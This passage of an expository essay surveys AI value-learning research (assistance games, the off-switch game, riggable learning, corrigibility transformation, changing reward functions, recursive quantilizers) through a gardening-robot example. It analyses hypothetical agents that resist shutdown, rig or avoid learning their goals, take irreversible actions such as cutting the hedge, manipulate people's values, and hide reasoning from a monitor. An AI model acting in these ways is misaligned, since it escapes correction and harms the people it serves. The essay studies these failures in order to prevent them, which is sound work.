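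This worked because the contractors could see the danger coming. They drew negative rewards when a clip showed the agent nearing the edge, so the agent learned to keep its distance. Rahtz and colleagues point out that there is no such warning when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the grip opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping the model generalizes to porcelain ones.

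In another arena, a standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. This agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from the contractors' curves instead and was the only one that could do the task. But the contractors had to recognise that touching the blocks was bad, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise. An owner can also judge only what a film shows her, so if a nest is hidden in the hedge, she may label a film of the hedge being trimmed as good.

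### Working while the goal is unknown

Once training ends, a ReQueST agent treats its learned reward as the truth. In an *assistance game*, the agent stays uncertain about the reward while it works. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define this as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. The assistant aims to maximise

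$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. She knows $\theta$ and the assistant doesn't, so it has to infer $\theta$ from what she does.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. The assistant then needs no special rule for when to ask or wait, because it compares those options with its other actions and picks the most valuable one.

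Suppose the owner has asked for a new flower bed in the lawn and gone out for an hour. The robot thinks she wants roses with probability 0.6 and tulips with probability 0.4. Digging takes an hour, and so does planting. The right flowers are worth 10, the wrong ones −5, and each hour until the bed is finished subtracts 1.

| Plan | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Dig, then plant roses without checking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 2 |
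| Wait for her, then dig and plant | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Dig now, then check and plant | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The robot should start with the work that both kinds of flower require and leave the choice between them until she is home. But suppose there is a 10% chance that it misheard her and she wants to keep the lawn, in which case digging it up is worth −20. Digging straight away is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. If waiting is worth 0 when she wants the lawn, waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot should wait for her before digging. To work this out, it needs the value −20, which it has not learned from her.

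The robot also has to decide how much to trust her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it. If the person always stops harmful plans and allows good ones, announcing the plan is never worse than acting at once or switching off.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the bed is ready and the robot announces that it will plant roses. The owner then decides whether to stop it, and she decides wrongly with probability $e$. If she stops it, the result is worth 0. Planting without asking is worth 4 and announcing is worth $6 - 8e$, so the robot should announce if she errs less than a quarter of the time. If the robot were 99% sure about the roses, planting at once would be worth 9.85 and announcing would be worth $9.9 - 9.95e$. Announcing would then be better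 only if she erred less than about once in 200 decisions.

The more certain the robot is, the less reason it has to let a fallible person stop it. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong has equally little reason to let a person stop it. Making the robot very uncertain doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that it would then defer so often that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

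Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build one of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses without seeing the plans. A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its guesses were wrong and each wrong block lost a point. Their algorithm predicts the player's actions and the rewards separately, then plans using both. With the resulting assistant, a simulated player needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

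In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest. This is an example of learning values from very little evidence, but the evidence came from a real mistake. The mistake was harmless because players can break a misplaced block. The assistant had also trained on a large collection of houses and a model of how people build them. A gardening robot would need similar knowledge about what owners want and how they show it.

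*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient algorithms for this kind of learning in games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. The paper compares total reward over all the rounds with that of the best pair of policies in hindsight. That total can be good even if the round with the hedge goes badly, so the guarantee does not rule out a mistake that cannot be undone.

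### When a means looks like an end

These methods infer what people want from what they choose, but people often choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

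Suppose the robot shows the owner two clips that both begin with a lawn. One ends with the lawn unchanged and the other with a muddy trench. She hates mud, but she chooses the trench because it means tulips later. A common method of reward learning assumes that the probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t) - \sum_{t} r(s'_t)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and the sums cover only the states in each clip. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who also counts the value of each clip's last state, meaning the future reward she expects from there (relative to the long-run average). They prove that if the clips are single steps and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the common method learns this value instead of the reward. The robot would conclude that the owner likes mud.

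The main example has three states, which we can picture as stages of a flower bed. The soil takes 15 weeks on average to become soft enough to dig. Digging brings a week of mud, worth −1, followed by a week of tulips, worth 20, and then the wait starts again. A robot that grows tulips earns 19 every 17 weeks on average, or about 1.1 per week.

Suppose the robot has learned all of this correctly, except that it values a week of mud at 2. By its own measure, growing tulips earns 22 every 17 weeks, or about 1.3 per week, while keeping the bed muddy earns 2 every week. The robot therefore digs forever, and the owner gets −1 every week, the worst average possible in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward and value leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

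The theorem covers only this small example, and they say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In experiments from 2018, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Rahtz and colleagues faced the same problem in their arena, where the contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stand beside it. They fixed this by programming a large bonus for eating the apple, which they could do because they already knew eating was the goal.

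A robot can mistake a means for an end without anyone noticing, as long as the two go together. If an owner's hedge keeps out road noise, her choices are consistent with valuing either hedges or quiet. If she then moves to a silent lane with a view of the hills, a robot that learned to value hedges will still plant one, blocking the view.

The robot could expose this mistake in advance by showing her an imagined quiet garden with no hedge. Reddy and colleagues make a similar point with the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between harming several people and diverting a train so that it harms one. Two moral theories may give the same answer for every ordinary journey, so only an unusual case can show which one a person holds. But the robot must consider both explanations to find such a case. If all its networks predict that she loves hedges, their predictions about the quiet garden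 will match, and the robot may never show it to her.

### A system that only predicts

ReQueST and assistance games still end with an agent acting on what it has learned. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose leaving out the acting. They argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody specified, such as their own survival. As a safer alternative, they propose *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals. It could help researchers and act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. For example, a gardening robot could submit its plan to cut down the hedge and go ahead only if Scientist AI estimated that the risk of harm was low enough.

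A system that never acts has no trials of its own to judge, so the regress doesn't start for it. But it still needs evidence, and evidence drawn only from what other people and machines have done can't cover what none of them has tried. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, nothing indicates which of two actions leads to disaster, so even a perfect predictor could only report that each has an even chance of being the disastrous one. That is better than false confidence, but it doesn't help the robot choose between them.

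The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If people write that definition, they are supplying the values. If the system infers the definition from what people do, it may confuse means with ends, as other learners do.

A sceptic could add that a predictor doesn't remain harmless once people use it. If someone repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve a goal and carried out each answer, the two together would behave much like an agent. The guardrail partly addresses this objection, because it could make agents safer without requiring everyone to give them up. But it only works if the people who run the agents use it and heed its warnings.

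### What the owner cannot know in advance

ReQueST assumes that the user knows which states are good, and an assistance game assumes that the person knows her own goal. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody has this knowledge before making some of life's biggest choices.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers the choice of whether to have a child. People naturally decide by imagining what being a parent would be like for them. But Paul argues that nobody can know this before becoming a parent, so they can't estimate how much they would value it, and standard decision theory needs such estimates to compare the options. She concludes that a choice based on these projections is not rational, whether it is to have a child or to remain childless.

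Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if someone learns from it what it is like and could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. Other people can report that it smells of dead rats or that everyone either loves or despises it, but a newcomer can't learn from this whether she will love or despise it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what someone cares about, and becoming a parent is often transformative in both ways.

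*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a reply to Paul, accepts that some experiences teach us things we couldn't otherwise learn but argues that we can still estimate their value beforehand, because new experiences resemble familiar ones. Someone who has never eaten durian may have eaten strong cheese and custard, and someone without children may have looked after a niece for a week. According to the reply, this partial knowledge is often enough to assign probabilities to how much we would like the experience, which is all that decision theory needs. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that the natural way of deciding is rational as long as we have reasonable expectations about the experience.

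The replies seem right that people can usually make some estimate. But the estimate can be very uncertain, and a robot that learns only from films may not detect that. Suppose it asks the owner about turning her lawn into a wildflower meadow. She has never lived with one, but she imagines it would be untidy and labels a hundred films of meadows as bad. The networks' predictions come to agree with one another, so the robot's measure of uncertainty falls, even though the owner knows no more about living with a meadow than before.

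A robot could allow for this by treating her labels as guesses. Suppose she is equally likely to love the meadow, which would be worth 8 a year, or to hate it, which would be worth −10 a year. The average is −1, so if she had to choose permanently, she should keep the lawn. But she could try the meadow for a year and have the robot mow it if she hated it. Over ten years, this trial is worth an average of 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35. A learner confined to films could recommend the trial, but it couldn't learn the result without someone living with a real meadow.

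This matters less for many of the worst harms. The contractors knew that falling off a cliff was bad without having done it, and most people can judge a film of a house fire without having lived through one. Learning from imagined cases is therefore better suited to avoiding harms that people already understand than to discovering new things they might value. The hedge is an intermediate case, because the owner can picture the stumps but may not know how much she would enjoy the extra light or miss the birds.

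Some researchers have dropped the assumption that people know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that helps a person play a row of slot machines while she is still learning which ones she prefers. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan connected this work to Paul's argument, noting that people may have to try durian to find out whether they like it. If a robot assumes its owner already knows her tastes, it will order more durian after she buys one, even though she may only have been curious.

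A robot that helps a person has to give her room to experiment. This is easy when she is choosing fruit, but she can't try parenthood for a year and then undo it. Parenthood can also change what she cares about, so she may later judge the choice by different values from the ones she had when she made it.

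## What if exploring changes the values being learned?

A robot can change what someone cares about, just as parenthood can. The methods discussed so far mostly treat the owner's wishes as a fact that the robot can discover but not affect. The post *reward function learning the value function* compares this to looking up what is right on a read-only list. If the robot can also write on the list, it can choose what it will "learn". Theorists call such a process an *influenceable learning process* because its result depends on the agent's actions as well as facts about the world.

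### Learning on the job

In 2015, Armstrong used the term *motivated value selection* for cases where an agent's current values shape the values it learns later. An agent with no values would have no reason to learn, but the values it starts with can affect whom it asks, when it asks and how it phrases the question. For example, it might ask people when they are tired or use leading questions.

Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it is equally likely that it should make cakes or that it should make deaths. It can make one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to make. The agent can also ask which is right, and will believe the answer.

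Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it asks and hears "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

We can fix this by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it would hold after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But the problem comes back if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split if it doesn't ask.

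The proof that information about values is never worth less than zero, before subtracting any losses from gathering it, assumes that the correct values are the same whether or not the agent asks. The proof doesn't apply here because asking changes the standard by which the agent scores itself.

An agent that knows it will hear "cake" should already believe "cake". Armstrong turns this into a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. If $C(u)$ means that utility function $u$ is the correct one, then for every action $a$,

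$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent can still change its mind completely, but it can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction.

Even this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to make, and a reliable source is about to say that the right option is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But the agent expects 1.5 without the message and 1 with it, so it avoids the message. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cakes are easier". He admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

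### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which contains the example of the two parents and two careers, generalises these conditions. A complete history $h_n$ lists everything the agent does and observes over $n$ steps. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. This definition is broad enough to cover even a robot that writes its own goal on a piece of paper and then reads it.

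Averaging the reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function after that history:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The process is *unriggable* if, after any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior over possible environments. An agent with an unriggable process can find out more about its reward function, but it can't push the average result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

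The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi),$$

where $\mu$ is an environment. In other words, the agent is only working out which environment it is in, and the environment determines which reward function is correct.

In the career example, the agent asks one parent and adopts whatever answer it gets. Whether it can steer this process depends on what it believes about the parents:

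| What the agent believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, the agent learns the same fact from asking either one. But if it knows that they disagree and what each will say, it chooses its career when it chooses which parent to ask.

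The middle row is less obvious because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the agent can't favour one. But in the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother makes the agent certain that banker is right, while asking the father makes it certain that doctor is. No rule can assign both answers to the same world, so the process is influenceable.

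Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a particular direction:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The right side doesn't depend on the policy. If beliefs about reward functions come only from beliefs about environments, their average can't depend on the policy either.

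The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. Constructing it may require a larger set of environments and some odd reward functions. For the middle row, the new process uses mixtures that neither parent ever recommended. If both parents would say banker, it assigns one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If they would disagree, it assigns half of each. Averaging over what remains unknown after asking gives the same reward function as the original process, whatever the answer.

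According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the new process also stays stable when the agent gets extra information. If the agent learns that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor", the original process becomes riggable, but the new one still gives each reward a weight of one half.

An unriggable learning process doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In another example from *Pitfalls*, an agent is meant to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has an even chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

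### A robot with a lever

*reward function learning the value function* describes a household robot that doesn't know whether its job is to cook or to wash. Two uncooked pizzas lie one step north of it and a patch of mud one step south. A lever two steps east sets its job to cooking, and another one step west sets it to washing. Until the robot reaches a lever, both jobs are equally likely to be right. If cooking is right, cooking both pizzas is worth 1, and if washing is right, cleaning up the mud is worth 0.5. Each step subtracts 0.05 either way.

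The robot could cook the pizzas and stop. Or it could cook them, walk to the cooking lever and then stop, which takes four steps instead of one:

| Plan | If cooking is right | If washing is right | Value to the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, go to the lever, then stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The second plan is worse under both reward functions, but the robot prefers it. After the first plan, its job is still uncertain, so it averages the two outcomes. In the second plan, walking to the lever achieves nothing except to establish that cooking was the right job, which gives the robot full credit for the pizzas it has already made.

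*Pitfalls* proves that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. With a riggable process, it is always possible to make the agent choose such a policy by changing which reward function each answer stands for.

In the next version of the example, there are no levers, and the owner stands where the cooking lever was. She has already decided which job she wants done. Going to ask her and then doing that job is worth 0.75 if she wants cooking and 0.25 if she wants washing, or 0.5 on average. Doing both jobs without asking takes only three steps and is worth 0.6, so the robot does both. This seems reasonable because the second job is quick.

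But a robot may be able to save time by inventing an answer. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* warns that an agent may randomise its preferences, as a sort of artificial learning, if real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose this robot's learning process also accepts a coin toss as an answer. The robot can toss a coin, do whichever job comes up and stop. By the robot's own measure, this plan is worth (0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 0.7. The process is still unriggable, because a fair coin favours neither job. But measured by what the owner wants, the plan is worth only 0.325, because the robot does the wrong job half the time.

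### Questions the agent avoids

A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning. In the grid experiments in *Pitfalls*, money is worth 10 if banker is the right career, and a stethoscope is worth 1 if doctor is the right career. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor".

If the agent asks, its reward function becomes the doctor's, and the most it can earn is less than 1. If it doesn't ask, both careers stay equally likely, and it values going straight to the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it takes the money without asking. Both parents would have endorsed the doctor's reward function, under which the agent gets −0.1 for this choice. It would have got 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

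A gardening robot with this flaw might be evenly split between wanting more light and wanting to keep the hedge, and know that the owner would tell it to keep the hedge. It would have a reason to cut the hedge down while she was out. It would record the result as good, because it would never have received the answer that made the result bad. Cutting the hedge down would also end the inquiry, because the owner could no longer tell the robot to leave it alone.

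### Removing the reason to steer

*Pitfalls* offers a general fix and illustrates it with an envelope. An agent that pursues whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal, but one that pursues whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own instructions. The designers could instead tell the agent to pursue what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if they had never turned it on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

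Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and define the correct reward function in each environment by what the agent would have learned there if it had followed $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

In the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother, so the correct career became the one she would name. When both parents would say doctor, the repaired agent went directly to the stethoscope.

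The repair is only as good as the default, and designers must specify many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as the mother. *Pitfalls* warns that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to choose between a process that the agent can't steer and one that the designers can easily correct.

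Armstrong's 2015 paper suggests letting people change the agent's utility function but making the agent indifferent to the change. If the agent switches from $u$ to $v$, its utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u),$$

where $u \to v$ means that the switch happens and $u \to u$ that it fails. Suppose the agent expects 10 from continuing with $u$ and 3 from working for $v$. After the switch, it expects 3 − 3 + 10 = 10. If it expected 300 from $v$, the total would still be 10, so it has no reason to hurry the switch or prevent it.

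But until the switch, the agent acts as if it will pursue $u$ forever. Suppose the robot now values light and knows that tomorrow the owner will make it value the hedge. It will still cut down the hedge today for a slightly brighter kitchen. Armstrong says the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He considers this necessary to the design, though possibly undesirable.

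*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a newer approach to making agents accept changes. A goal is *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that people send through designated channels. In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on the way to its target. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests.

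Hudson first lets the agent refuse any request at no cost, so it has no reason to make the detour. The new goal then rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, $a_1$ means taking it while accepting them, and $Q_G$ is the long-run value of an action under the original goal. The agent considers only this immediate reward. With some made-up values and $\delta = 0.1$, its options look like this:

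| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal without loss of performance, as long as the original goal assigns no value to which goal the agent has. The transformation worked in simple grid worlds. Changing only the prompt drastically reduced how often language models obscured their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

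This removes a reason to resist correction, but it doesn't make the agent wait to be corrected. Apart from accepting updates, the transformed agent pursues its original goal. If cutting down the hedge serves that goal, the robot will cut it down and then accept a new goal. Hudson suggests that the original goal can include keeping people informed and avoiding harm, but then a designer has to supply those values.

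### When the owner changes

A corrigible robot will accept the owner's next instruction, but that instruction may reflect values that the robot has already changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a *dynamic reward MDP*, which adds a cognitive state $\theta$ to the ordinary MDP. This state covers everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

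In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. If the system adds up the value Bob places on each step at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can change permanently from the first to the second. A system that maximises reward as the person feels it, and plans far enough ahead, will cause the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it. Planning only one step ahead is also unsafe, because the system may choose clickbait, which attracts attention now but later loses the user's trust.

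We could instead judge everything by the values a person has at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

Changing the owner's values is a worse kind of irreversible mistake than cutting down her hedge. If the robot only cuts down the hedge, she can see the stumps, remember the hedge and complain. If it first persuades her that hedges are ugly, she won't complain, and a safeguard that relies on her reports of harm will count this as a success. Restoring her old opinion would be difficult, and she would no longer want the robot to try.

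An agent that judges outcomes by a person's first opinion can also cause her to abandon that opinion. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. When he then finds that he hates the life, the assistant keeps him working as a poet because his earlier self wanted it.

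### Learning or manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system when people's values can change:

| Whose values count | Main cost |
| --- | --- |
| The person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's values at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's values at the start | Can lock them in, or treat people as Derek's assistant does |
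| The values they would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping their values improve beyond that, and can still influence them |
| Their values at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | May allow little except inaction |
| Their present values, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and allows clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
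| Every set of values they could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The last and most cautious standard allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing on every reward function the person could come to have. Among those policies, it picks one for which any alternative that scores higher on one reward function scores lower on another. Suppose the owner now likes lawns but could come to like meadows, and doing nothing is worth 0. Turning the whole lawn into a meadow is worth −10 by her present values and 8 by her possible later ones, so the robot may not do it. Planting a patch of wildflowers behind the shed is worth 1 and 3, so the robot may do that. But if the patch were worth even slightly less than 0 to her now, the robot would have to leave the garden alone.

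That rules out a lot of influence that people are later glad to have had. For example, a reluctant owner might hate her first gardening lesson and love every one after it. Most people would judge those lessons differently from Bob's conspiracy theories, even if we gave both cases the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure alone is sometimes not enough to determine which outcome is right.

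The model leaves out much of how the owner's opinions change. A robot could persuade her to like meadows by taking her to see one in June and again in February, or by showing her flattering pictures every day and hiding the ones taken in winter. If she starts and ends with the same opinions in both cases, we may not be able to tell the two methods apart using the standards in the table. Most people would call the visits learning and the pictures manipulation, because the visits give her a fair chance to decide that she doesn't like meadows.

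Knowing the owner better wouldn't solve this problem, because Carroll and colleagues find no standard without serious drawbacks even when they assume that the system already knows every reward function she could have and what would cause each change. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count. They also suggest letting reward functions cover the changes themselves, so that a person could object to how someone altered her values even if she liked the result. The robot could then ask the owner which kinds of persuasion she would accept before it tried any. Her answer would be evidence about how the robot should learn her values, but the robot would need a way to learn that too.

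## Can an agent learn how to learn values, at every level?

The robot could learn which kinds of persuasion the owner accepts the way it learns about hedges, by treating her answers as evidence. It would then have to know how to interpret those answers, which it could also try to learn. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) suggests continuing this series instead of looking for a place to stop. A single learning process would learn what is valuable, how to learn what is valuable, how to learn that, and so on without end.

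Demski's main example is how people learn a language. No known set of rules or texts defines correct English, and teachers make mistakes. Yet nearly every child learns to tell mistakes from correct usage, and some end up writing better than their teachers. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour of this kind. Rules, examples and approval all give evidence about it, but none of them defines it.

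Machine learning usually needs a *loss function*, a formula that scores how badly the learner is doing. A designer who can't write down the owner's values can have the robot learn them, but must then write a formula that scores how well it learns them. If that formula is flawed, the robot could learn a better one, but this would require another formula. Demski thinks each step up gains something, because people can give useful feedback at several levels. The owner might tell the robot what to do ("Leave the hedge alone"), what she values ("I care more about the birds than the light"), or how to learn her values from what she says ("Ignore what I say just before lunch").

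The owner will probably never comment on levels much higher than that. In a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski warns that uncertainty would stay very high at levels without feedback, making learning at the levels below almost impossible. The robot therefore has to apply what it learns at one level to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a good starting point at nearly every level. If the robot learns that the owner's hurried remarks are unreliable, it can apply this to both a hurried "cut it down" and a hurried "just do what I say".

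### What a remark is worth and what it means

Suppose the owner says, a little doubtfully, that she wants the hedge cut down. The robot can account for her doubt with a *Jeffrey update*, which sets its probability that she does want this to a chosen figure, such as 80%. It can also use *virtual evidence*, which specifies only how strongly the remark counts. If she is four times as likely to say this when she wants the hedge cut down as when she doesn't, a robot that was 50% sure becomes 80% sure, while one that was 10% sure becomes 31% sure. With either method, later evidence can outweigh the remark.

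But the robot may also need to revise its interpretation of what she meant. Demski calls feedback *reinterpretable* if a system can revise its interpretation in this way. When people call something "weird", they may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. The robot should consider both meanings until it learns how its owner uses the word. It should also keep what it learned from a label even if it drops the category. If it decides that "weed" is not a useful botanical term, it should still remember which plants she wanted removed.

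A commenter on the post suggested that the robot start by assuming that someone is trying to communicate with it. It would then ask why its owner chose the words "tidy up along the fence". If she had wanted the hedge felled, she would probably have said so, which makes that reading unlikely. The robot could even treat its own program as a message from its designers, which might contain mistakes. Demski liked the idea but objected that it builds in one model of communication, which the robot might never improve on. The commenter largely agreed, and added that essentially no theory showed that it could.

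### Feedback on how the robot thinks

Sometimes the owner objects to the robot's reasoning but not its conclusion. If it decides to keep the hedge because she seemed too tired to argue, she may be happy with the decision and still tell it not to reason that way again. Demski calls this kind of correction *process-level feedback*.

In principle, a Bayesian robot can accept this kind of feedback by deleting a hypothesis whose reasoning is bad, but it learns nothing general from the deletion. Suppose it has three similar hypotheses under which it should manipulate its owner, each with a probability of 0.2, and one under which it should be honest, with a probability of 0.4. If the owner deletes one of the manipulative hypotheses, the robot rescales the rest to add up to 1. The other two manipulative hypotheses each rise to 0.25, although the deletion should have made the robot suspicious of them.

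A designer could add a second level that learns to recognise manipulative hypotheses, but the owner could not correct that level's reasoning. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that handles feedback. According to *Four Motivations*, this is hard because how far the robot trusts a hypothesis may depend on what that hypothesis recommends about whom to trust. New evidence would then change the robot's trust in some hypotheses, which would change its trust in others, and it is unclear how to calculate the result.

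### Recursive quantilizers

Demski offers a first attempt at a system that meets these requirements. Its building block is a *quantilizer*, which takes a trusted distribution $S$ over possible outputs, a value function $V$ that ranks them, and a fraction $p$. The quantilizer then samples at random from the top $p$ of $S$, as ranked by $V$.

Suppose $S$ describes the gardener's usual working days and $p$ is 10%. The robot picks at random from the tenth of those days that $V$ ranks highest. If one in 10,000 of the gardener's days ends in catastrophe, then even if $V$ ranks all the catastrophic days at the top, the robot's risk is at most

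$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

An agent that maximised a faulty $V$ could choose a catastrophe every time. The quantilizer limits the damage because it picks at random from the actions $V$ rates highly, instead of always taking the top one.

Someone still has to supply $V$, $S$ and $p$, so Demski has the system learn them as well. The procedure works as follows:

1. Each candidate is a package that contains an output (such as a plan for the day), a value function, a trusted distribution and a fraction.
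2. The system draws three packages. It takes the value function from one, the trusted distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
3. It runs a quantilizer with these three parts, and the result is a new package. The value functions therefore have to rank whole packages.
4. It produces each of the three packages in the same way, from three earlier ones. Ten levels require 59,049 starting packages.
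5. It adds levels until another one would make no difference, then takes the plan from the final package.

In step 5, the system has reached a *stationary distribution* $D$. If it draws packages $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ from $D$ and runs the quantilizer $Q$ on them, the results again follow $D$:

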